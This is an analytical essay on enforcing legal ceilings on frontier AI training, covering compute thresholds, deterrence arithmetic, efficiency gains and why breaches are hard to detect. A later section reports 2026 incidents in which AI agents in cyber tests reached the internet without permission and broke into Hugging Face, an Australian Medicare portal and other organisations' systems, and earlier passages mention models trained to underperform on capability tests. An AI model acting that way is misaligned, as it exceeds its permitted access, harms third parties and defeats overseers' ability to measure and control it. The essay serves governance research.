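# Enforcing hard limits on frontier AI development: the detection problem and the case for bounties

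## What is a hard limit on AI development, and what does enforcing one take?

A hard limit on AI development is a rule that forbids a kind of development outright. It would apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2026 legislators in Washington and London introduced bills containing such limits. Writing a limit is probably easier than enforcing it. Developers work in private and hold most of the evidence of what they have done, so anyone who wants a limit enforced has to explain how breaches would be detected.

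A model acquires its abilities during training. The developer starts with a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. This can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, that the chips perform. (Engineers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed.) A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations every second would need about 317 years to perform 10²⁵ of them, while ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days.

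### Ceilings and duties

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies. The rule's requirements can vary widely.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains two hard limits. The first is a pause on systems above a computing threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training) until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The second limit is a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary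 of the bill, defines this by ability, as a system that equals or beats people across a broad range of mental tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used a threshold differently in a bill from autumn 2025. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, but they could train models of any size. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires even less. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

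The difference matters for enforcement because breaches of a ceiling are normally hidden. Anyone can see when a developer has not published a safety plan, but outsiders cannot tell a developer that has trained a forbidden model and kept it internal from one that has trained nothing. The contrast isn't perfect, since a company can also hide an incident it had a duty to report.

### The four steps of enforcement

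Enforcing a limit requires defining the breach, detecting it, proving it and punishing it, in that order. Bloomington, Indiana, is a small test case. On 4 November 2026 its city council passed an ordinance against superintelligence, with fines of up to $2,500 a day. The ordinance covers distribution and deployment in the city but not development, according to the wording reproduced in RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026). As of 9 November, it still needed the mayor's approval and publication.

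Enforcing a hard limit requires an agreed definition of what is banned. Councilmember Dave Rollo, who wrote a city ordinance banning superintelligence, said the city cannot currently enforce it because experts disagree about where superintelligence begins (Indiana Public Media, *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ban to an ordinance against drugs that are too strong and asked, "How will we know?" Without a definition, no one can establish a breach, and a developer can carry on in good conscience while the meaning is disputed.

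Even with a perfect definition, the city would be unable to detect violations. RedState is hostile to the ordinance, but it fairly points out that an officer who saw the app open on an office computer could not tell whether the software behind it fell under the ban. Without detection, a limit restrains only the developers who meant to obey it anyway. They lose ground to any rival that did not, which is close to the opposite of what the limit's supporters want.

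Proving a breach is also harder than noticing one. A competitor may suspect a breach, or an employee may repeat a rumour, but an authority that wants to penalise a company with good lawyers needs records of how many chips ran, for how long and on what, and the developer holds those records. A commentary in the National Law Review observes that frontier companies possess technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack, and Bloomington's council did not explain how the city would obtain software belonging to a company in another state. An authority without the records can drop the case or punish on suspicion, but a developer that expects a penalty whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

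Enforcement also depends on the penalty. Rollo says fines of $2,500 a day would not matter to OpenAI, but argues that hundreds of cities passing the same law would force higher-level lawmakers to take the subject seriously. That seems a reasonable defence of the ordinance as a petition, but as a limit it would leave a developer free to treat the fine as a running cost. Sanders and Casar's penalties are far harsher, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

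A weakness at any step lowers the chance that a breach is punished, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If an authority notices 70% of breaches, proves 70% of those it notices, and successfully imposes a penalty in 80% of the cases it proves, a developer is punished for only about 39% of its breaches. The enforcement gap is the difference between what a limit forbids and what a developer would be caught and punished for.

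### The deterrence condition

The standard way of thinking about how large a gap a limit can tolerate comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). The paper sets aside theories about criminal character and assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their basic motives.

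The simplest version takes three quantities. Let *g* be the developer's gain from the breach, over and above what it could earn lawfully. Let *f* be the penalty. Let *p* be the detection probability, meaning the chance that somebody notices the breach and proves it, and assume that proof always leads to the penalty. With probability 1 − *p* the developer ends up with *g*, and with probability *p* it ends up with *g* − *f*. The average works out at *g* − *pf*. A developer that cares only about the average will therefore hold back when

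*p* × *f* > *g*

or, in words, when detection probability times penalty exceeds the gain.

A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion stands to gain $500 million by training a forbidden model. A $1 million penalty cannot deter it, because even if detection is certain, the developer comes out $499 million ahead. Fines at Bloomington's rate would take about 548 years to equal the gain. A penalty of 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, deters the developer only if the probability of detection exceeds 500/1,200, or about 42%. At the 39% of the earlier example, the expected penalty is about $470 million, so the developer can still expect to gain about $30 million from the breach.

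In this version, a convicted developer pays the fine but keeps its gain. If an authority also takes the gain away, for instance by having the forbidden model destroyed before it earns anything, the condition weakens to *p* > *g*/(*g* + *f*), because a convicted developer then gains nothing and loses *f*.

| Penalty | Detection probability needed if the developer keeps the $500 million | Needed if it also forfeits the $500 million |
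|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No probability is high enough | 99.8% |
| $1.2 billion | 42% | 29% |
| $5 billion | 10% | 9% |
| $50 billion | 1% | 1% |

Forfeiture helps most where fines are small. But it is harder to carry out than a fine, because it depends on catching the developer early, and because destroying a model does not remove what the engineers learned by building it.

A larger fine can make up for a lower probability of detection, as the table suggests, but only up to what a company can pay. For offenders who are neutral about risk, only the product of *p* and *f* matters. Because catching them is expensive, Becker concluded that society's losses are lowest when the probability is close to zero and the punishment is high enough to make up for it. But at a detection probability of 1%, the fine for a frontier developer would have to exceed $50 billion, which is more than the hypothetical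 company's annual revenue. Prison can deter people whom a fine would not, and Becker's model can include it by converting a sentence into money, as lost earnings plus the value that the person places on lost freedom. However, people can easily discount a sentence that they are very unlikely to receive.

Some evidence on that last point comes from a distant field. Becker cited studies of seven major felonies in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. In his model, this means that the offenders liked risk. We don't know whether the heads of AI companies do too, but they are not obviously averse to it, since several of them publicly warn that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe.

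The $500 million gain is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody outside the developer knows the real figure, and the developer may be guessing too. If it believes the forbidden model would bring in $5 billion, the $1.2 billion fine won't deter it even if detection is certain. Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of the chance of being caught, so even excellent detection methods won't deter developers who don't know about them.

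Becker also asked how many offences a society should permit, because enforcement costs money and, beyond some point, preventing one more offence costs more than the harm it would do. People who favour hard limits on AI tend to reject that trade-off because they think a single breach could do irreparable harm, which a fine collected afterwards would not undo. If they are right about the harm, enforcing the limit requires a probability of conviction near 1 and a punishment greater than the offender's gain, as Becker described for the case where deterrence is the only aim. Someone who thinks the harm would be modest would stop spending on enforcement much sooner. Much of the disagreement over how intrusive enforcement should be therefore comes from disagreement about how much harm a breach would do.

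### Where things stand in late 2026

No American law in force, federal or state, appears to set a ceiling on AI development. The Sanders–Casar bill went to committee in both chambers. In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. That assessment is out of date because the Democrats won both houses in November, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress sits in January. The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as under revision, would add duties rather than a ceiling, in the form of disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. The states that have legislated have also chosen duties.

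Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in September that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. It is not law either. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP only as the threshold at which extra duties begin.

The White House has preferred an agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". Under the accord, companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review's commentary notes that it creates no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising it. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety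 measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticizes the accord's wording. The official says government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a binding security agreement because no conduct could contradict them. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky similarly complains that the signatories left terms such as "alignment" undefined and proposed no way to measure them. The accord also contains no ceiling on AI development. Its outside auditors might one day help detect breaches, if a law defined what counts as one.

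If Congress passed the 10²⁵ pause with its penalties intact, the limit would be reasonably well defined and the punishment would be severe, so enforcement would depend mainly on the probability of detecting a breach. The people best placed to raise that probability work for the developer, which pays their salaries and may well own the only records, while the outsiders who most want to know can't see inside the company. A bounty, which is a payment promised in advance to anyone who exposes a proven breach, is meant to change that. Its advocates have to explain who would notice a breach and why they would report it.

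## Can a limit be written so that a breach is recognisable?

The Sanders–Casar bill defines one of its limits by training computation and the other by what a system can do. Legislators could also ban certain types of research, or define a limit by outcome, as in proposals to ban "AI that could cause extinction". This choice determines what an accuser has to prove and how long it takes for the proof to appear.

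| Line drawn by | What would prove a breach | When the evidence exists | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Plans for the run, and records of chips and running time | Partly before training, the rest during it | The developer, and a cloud company if the developer rents chips |
| Measured capability | Test results from the trained model | Reliably only after training | The developer, and any outside testers it lets in |
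| Type of research | Code, internal documents, testimony | From the start of the project | The researchers and their employer |
| Outcome | The harm, or expert opinion that harm was likely | After the harm, or in disputed form before it | The public, or rival experts |

### Counting operations

Developers know before training starts roughly how much computation a model will need. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) points out that they already work this out from the design of the network and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations (FLOP) at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer could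 hardly claim to have crossed a 10²⁵ ceiling by accident. The drafters of the EU's AI Act relied on this predictability, reasoning that companies reserve computing capacity in advance and can therefore tell whether they will pass the threshold.

After training, an investigator can check the total amount of computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so if a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has a record of how many chip-hours it used.

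The breach also comes before the model is finished. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but would pass a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP on the twelfth day. An authority that learned of the run that day would have more than a hundred days to stop it.

The count measures the size of a training run, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Pistillo and colleagues want thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny, but a ban would use them to decide which models are illegal, which is harder. It would outlaw some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones, particularly in biology, where useful models need far less computation. Supporters of a ban also disagree on the number. Pistillo and colleagues list proposals at 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so only the lower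 limit would have made it illegal.

### Why a ceiling has to fall

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, through better algorithms and better data. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be matched two years later with about a ninth of that, or 1.1 × 10²⁵. A developer could then stay well under a 10²⁶ ceiling and still reach the abilities it was meant to prevent.

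The threefold figure may be too low. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Anson Ho, who reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because developers rarely publish their training computation and few tests stay useful for long.

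The individual estimates don't all measure the same thing. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about threefold from the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models on a common scale of ability, and its main method gives about sixfold. At the top, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has an headline figure of sixtyfold, although its author expects about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Barnett also works.)

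| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Ceiling must halve every | What took 10²⁶ FLOP takes, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 18 months | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 20× | MIRI, expectation | 2.8 months | 2.5 × 10²³ |
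| 60× | MIRI, headline figure | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

Legislatures are too slow to keep up with the speeds in the lower half of the table. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Legislatures can hand the job to a regulator, as the EU did when it let the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could let an American agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. They also discuss defining the ceiling in "effective compute", which would adjust for efficiency as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. More crudely, the law could include a schedule of cuts to the ceiling. Developers would then know the ceiling in advance, but the schedule would rest on a guess about a number that experts put anywhere between 1.6 and 60.

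As the ceiling falls, it also restricts more people. Pistillo and colleagues count over 200 models above 10²³ FLOP in data from 2024. A ceiling lowered that far would apply well beyond the handful of companies that hard limits are meant for. Barnett thinks the whole approach would probably fail if efficiency kept improving until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

One reason to think that a ceiling would erode more slowly than the higher estimates imply is that those estimates mostly describe how little computation a developer needs to reproduce an ability that somebody else already has. Part of that reduction comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training computation. Distillation needs a larger model to copy, so if developers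 obeyed the ceiling, they would have no forbidden model to learn from, though they could still copy the powerful models that already exist.

The other reason comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which breaks past efficiency gains down into separate innovations. Two of them account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute as training runs grow. The saving from replacing an older design with a modern transformer was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most progress works like this, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the improvements that undermine it.

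That would be good news for supporters of a cap, but I would not design a law around it, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10²³, a hundred thousand times further. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. Even at Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, regulators would need to halve a ceiling every eighteen months.

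### Computation that the count leaves out

"Training computation" usually means the computation used in the final run of the initial training stage. Developers then improve the model with further training, better prompting and other techniques. Pistillo and colleagues report that these can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would, while costing far less. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a 10²⁶ limit, then apply an improvement equivalent to ten times the training computation. The model would perform as if it had been trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

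Developers can also use more computation when the model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. In the estimates that Ho collects, early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training computation. Experiments and abandoned runs are also omitted. Final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on computation, according to the headline of a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

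The remedy is to count more of the computation, as the EU does by including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data before release. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. But if everything counts, a company that improves another company's model could cross the ceiling without realising it, because it may not know how much computation the first company used.

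A legislator could instead leave a safety margin. If later improvements may be worth a factor of 30 in compute, the ceiling would have to be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to keep developers from reaching capabilities that would otherwise take 10²⁷. This lower ceiling would also forbid models that nobody intended to improve that much.

### The limits in "Keep the Future Human"

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, proposes caps that cover both training and use. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most mental work.)

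- No more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total could go into any output of an AI model.
- No model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a speed that takes roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The speed cap covers some of the computation that a training ceiling misses, because it stops a developer from making up for a smaller model by running it at unlimited speed. Aguirre wants definitions of prohibited development to be "as crisp as possible". He chose a training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP because it was larger than any training run at the time, and he accepts that governments may have to lower it. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, training that took 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10²⁵ two years later, the level at which his scheme requires only a report.

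The caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that, unless they were quite low, they probably would not prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he relies on liability to address that risk. Companies would be liable without proof of fault for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, with personal criminal liability in some cases. They could escape this stricter standard by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or adequately controlled. Courts would therefore decide unclear cases using evidence about the particular system, while the outright ban would depend on a numerical limit.

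### Testing for abilities and policing research

A limit on capability is closer to what people fear, but Pistillo and colleagues explain that a developer can reliably establish a model's abilities only after training it, when the forbidden model already exists. Ordering the developer to delete it may not help. Barnett describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem, since ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

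The tests are also easy to dispute. They can show that a model has an ability, but not conclusively that it lacks one, and two competent testers may disagree because no standard method exists. A developer could also train a model to do badly on them. Someone claiming a bounty under a rule based on these tests would need access to the model and would have to rebut any experts the developer hired. Capability tests seem more useful as a supplement to a computing threshold, as in the EU, where the Commission can apply its stricter rules to a model below the threshold.

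Restrictions on research would allow much earlier action. Barnett's plan, which builds on a proposed international agreement led by the United States and China, would restrict work that increases general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train one model across many scattered sites. Aguirre suggests forbidding work on systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, escape confinement or deliberately deceive. Evidence of a breach would be in code, messages and people's memories, and Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers. He notes that few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret programme might attract attention. Such programmes would be harder to notice if AI systems took over the research.

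Permitted and forbidden research can look identical. An engineer who makes a small, legal model cheaper to train may have found a method that also makes a dangerous one cheaper. Whether the work broke a rule against "research that increases general capabilities" would therefore depend on its purpose or on how much it increased capabilities, and a colleague who reported it would have to persuade a judge about both.

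### Banning an outcome

A lawyer who posts as Katalina argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that a ban defined by human extinction could take effect only after the extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The law has to act on something earlier. European data protection law, for example, lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security without waiting for an intentional breach. Nuclear agreements use quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, rather than simply forbidding "weapons that might end humanity".

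Her argument is decisive against a ban on causing extinction. It is weaker against a ban on AI that *could* cause extinction, because a developer can break that rule while everyone is still alive. The law already punishes dangerous driving when nobody is hurt. But police can see how someone drives, and courts have judged many such cases. Proving that an AI could cause extinction would depend on experts, who disagree widely about how likely that is, and courts would have no earlier cases to consult.

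Katalina calls compute caps blunt and would prefer thresholds for abilities such as autonomous replication or systematic deception. But nobody can reliably measure a model's capacity for deception before training it, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb. The closest equivalent to that weight in AI is probably the FLOP count, which she wants to avoid using.

### Can the definition stay "a little fuzzy"?

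*The Goal*, a page on the Extinction Bounties website, takes the opposite view. The site advocates fine-insured bounties, in which an offender's fine pays whoever exposed the breach and compulsory insurance guarantees the money. It proposes enormous fines for developing unsafe AI and says that the exact definition can, and probably should, be left "a little fuzzy". Existing models and products built around them would generally be acceptable, but training a more powerful underlying model would "probably" deserve a fine.

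Vagueness can help deter developers from approaching a limit. A developer facing a ceiling of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP can plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ and hire lawyers to argue about what counts. Katalina expects companies to treat any loose ban this way, much as multinationals avoid tax without technically evading it, but that behaviour depends on penalties being modest. If the fine could destroy the company and nobody knew exactly where the line was, most developers would keep well away from it.

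They would also keep away from lawful work. Suppose the developer from the earlier example is considering a permitted project worth $500 million, and its lawyers see a 2% chance that a tribunal would wrongly call it a breach. With a $50 billion fine, the expected penalty is $1 billion, so the developer drops the project. Anyone who welcomes this because they think nearly all frontier research is too dangerous should say so and write a lower ceiling, which would have the same effect without leaving companies to guess what is legal.

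The stronger objection is that vagueness discourages the informants on whom the scheme depends. Suppose an engineer would lose $3 million in future earnings by reporting her employer for a $10 million bounty. Under a numerical ceiling, if her records give her a 90% chance of proving the breach, her expected bounty is $9 million. Under a vague limit, she might have the same chance of proving the facts but only a 30% chance that the tribunal would then classify them as a breach. Her expected bounty would fall to $2.7 million, less than she would lose by reporting, so she would be better off keeping quiet. Vagueness therefore lowers the chance of detecting real breaches as well as doubtful ones.

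Tribunals might clarify the definition over time, and insurers would have reason to publish standards for their clients, but the first informants would have to report before any of that happened. A bounty therefore needs a limit that an insider can check against records before deciding to report. For now, that means a published computation ceiling, with rules for counting computation and the dates on which the ceiling will be lowered. Regulators could keep a vaguer power to stop dangerous projects below the ceiling, provided that it carried no bounties or ruinous fines, since a developer could misjudge where that boundary lay.

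## Why can a developer break a limit without being seen?

Suppose a law limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer with a lawful data centre of 300,000 chips decides to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses 10,000 of the chips for about 116 days, assuming the speed in the earlier examples. It tests the finished model and gives it to its own researchers, but never releases it. Any training run of that size leaves the same kinds of evidence as this one.

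### Who holds the evidence

| Stage | Trace | Who holds it | What an outsider could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Plans, budgets, managers' messages | The developer | Nothing |
| Getting chips | Orders and deliveries, or a rental contract | The chipmaker, its distributors or a cloud company, and the developer | At best a rough number of chips, but not their purpose |
| Power | Meter readings, grid connection, waste heat | The electricity supplier and the developer | Power lines and heat from above; meter readings only if the supplier shares them |
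| Training | Job logs, which record what ran on which chips and for how long, and saved copies of the weights | The developer; a cloud company has billing records if the developer rents | Nothing |
| Testing | Scores and testers' notes | The developer, and any outside testers it invites | Nothing, unless somebody publishes them |
| Internal use | Usage records, and work done with the model's help | The developer | Nothing directly |
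| Every stage | What staff know | Employees and contractors | Only what one of them chooses to tell |

Outside companies hold part of the evidence about chips and power, so an authority could get it without asking the developer, but that evidence is the least informative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the power consumption of one Nvidia H100, a chip about as fast as those in the example, at 700 watts, similar to an average American home. The forbidden run's 10,000 chips need 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. The developer's 300,000 chips already draw about 210 megawatts, so the run accounts for roughly 3% of a load that the electricity supplier already bills for. The developer doesn't have to order anything new or add a power connection that might attract the supplier's attention.

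The job logs are much better evidence, because an investigator could use them to count the operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal for data-centre operators to keep a registry of how their chips are used. For each training run, the registry would contain the saved weights and everything needed to repeat the run, including the data and settings. The paper rates this as feasible within a year. However, many frontier developers operate their own data centres, where the company under suspicion would also be keeping the registry.

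Staff knowledge is different because the developer does not fully control it, but it may be incomplete. A technician might know that ten thousand chips have been busy since March but not what they are computing, while a researcher working on the training data might never see the total number of operations. An employee would probably need access to the logs to prove the breach without help from others.

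### Why lawful and unlawful runs look alike

A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal under the ceiling, and ten thousand chips would finish it in a little over ten days. Eleven such runs in a row would take about 115 days, and the single forbidden run takes 116. In either case, somebody watching the building and its electricity meter would see ten thousand chips running at heavy load for almost four months. The evidence of whether the developer trained eleven models or kept training the same one is in the logs and the saved weights.

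A developer also uses its chips to answer customers' questions, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data-centre chips can run programs unrelated to AI, so a verifier would need a way to tell the workloads apart. Better instruments could help. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), an outside power meter can detect some kinds of training, but the periodic pattern it picks up can also come from other work. In the example, the meter might correctly detect training in both cases, even though only one of them would be illegal.

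### What a release gives away

Releasing a product generates information about it through user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). If a developer sold a model far better than its permitted computation should allow, somebody would probably ask how it had managed that. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a more efficient training method, but an authority would at least have a reason to ask.

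Internal use produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently and reliably determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Even an investigator who obtained all of a company's test results might find that nobody had run the relevant test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that the public learns what a released system can do at or soon after its release, but that it is unclear whether developers assess their internal systems in the same way.

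A developer can profit from a forbidden model without selling it. Its researchers could use the model to write code, plan experiments and design the next model, which is why Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of the products customers see. The $500 million gain in the earlier example could come entirely from legal products that the forbidden model helped improve. Outsiders would see the company's legal models improving fairly quickly.

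Restrictions on research would be even harder to check from outside. An experiment may occupy a few chips for a few days, and its most valuable result may be an idea that a researcher can remember. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models also tend to change continuously, because no customers are waiting for a stable version. An inspector who wants to examine "the new model" may find that the developer altered it several times that month and never gave it a name.

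Regulators can see more of what companies do in some other dangerous industries than in AI. Kwon and Casper note that the American nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. AI laws mostly impose duties when a model is released, months after any breach of a training ceiling.

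### When developers learn late

Developers do not always know what has happened on their own systems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents show that a developer with full access to its own records can take a long time to discover something it was not looking for. They did not breach a development ceiling and are not evidence of deliberate evasion.

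| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July |

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the test isolated from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first signs of trouble to May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. A second alert on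 5 July led responders to a serious compromise of an internal server. They took the server offline, and cyber tests resumed two days later.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Investigators found evidence connecting OpenAI's agents with the attack only after another internal alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company had the records and its alarms worked, but the people who saw each sign did not realise how serious it was.

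Switching the models off also took longer than it first appeared. By 23 July OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of internal models behind the attack, but on 29 July the company shut down another version it had since identified. A developer ordered to stop using a forbidden model might therefore honestly but wrongly assure the regulator that it had done so.

The delay was longer in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, another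 four weeks later.

The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion either. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

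According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure led the company to begin a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the following day. They involved six runs, the earliest from April, so evidence of a break-in had been available for at least twelve weeks before the review found it. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that helped with the tests had realised that the test machines could reach the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

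These delays don't apply directly to a training ceiling. Ten thousand chips working for four months are much harder to overlook than six runs among 141,006, and the managers who ordered the training run know about it. The incidents are more relevant to limits on research or on how a developer uses its models, which may be breached without any manager deciding to. Kwon and Casper mention that companies can let internal AI systems launch training runs, so in principle even a computing limit could be breached this way. A developer's sincere statement that it knows of no breach is weak evidence unless somebody has searched for one.

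Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and its investigation helped OpenAI make the connection. A forbidden training run has no such victim. Nobody outside the company loses a password or finds an intruder on their network, so nobody outside has a reason to investigate.

### What an authority has to go on

Kwon and Casper describe the regulator's position as circular, because a regulator needs information to oversee developers but could compel them to provide it only through oversight. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for instance, would let officials request a developer's code, data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to investigate. New York's law requires developers to register, so the state knows who they are but not what systems they have internally.

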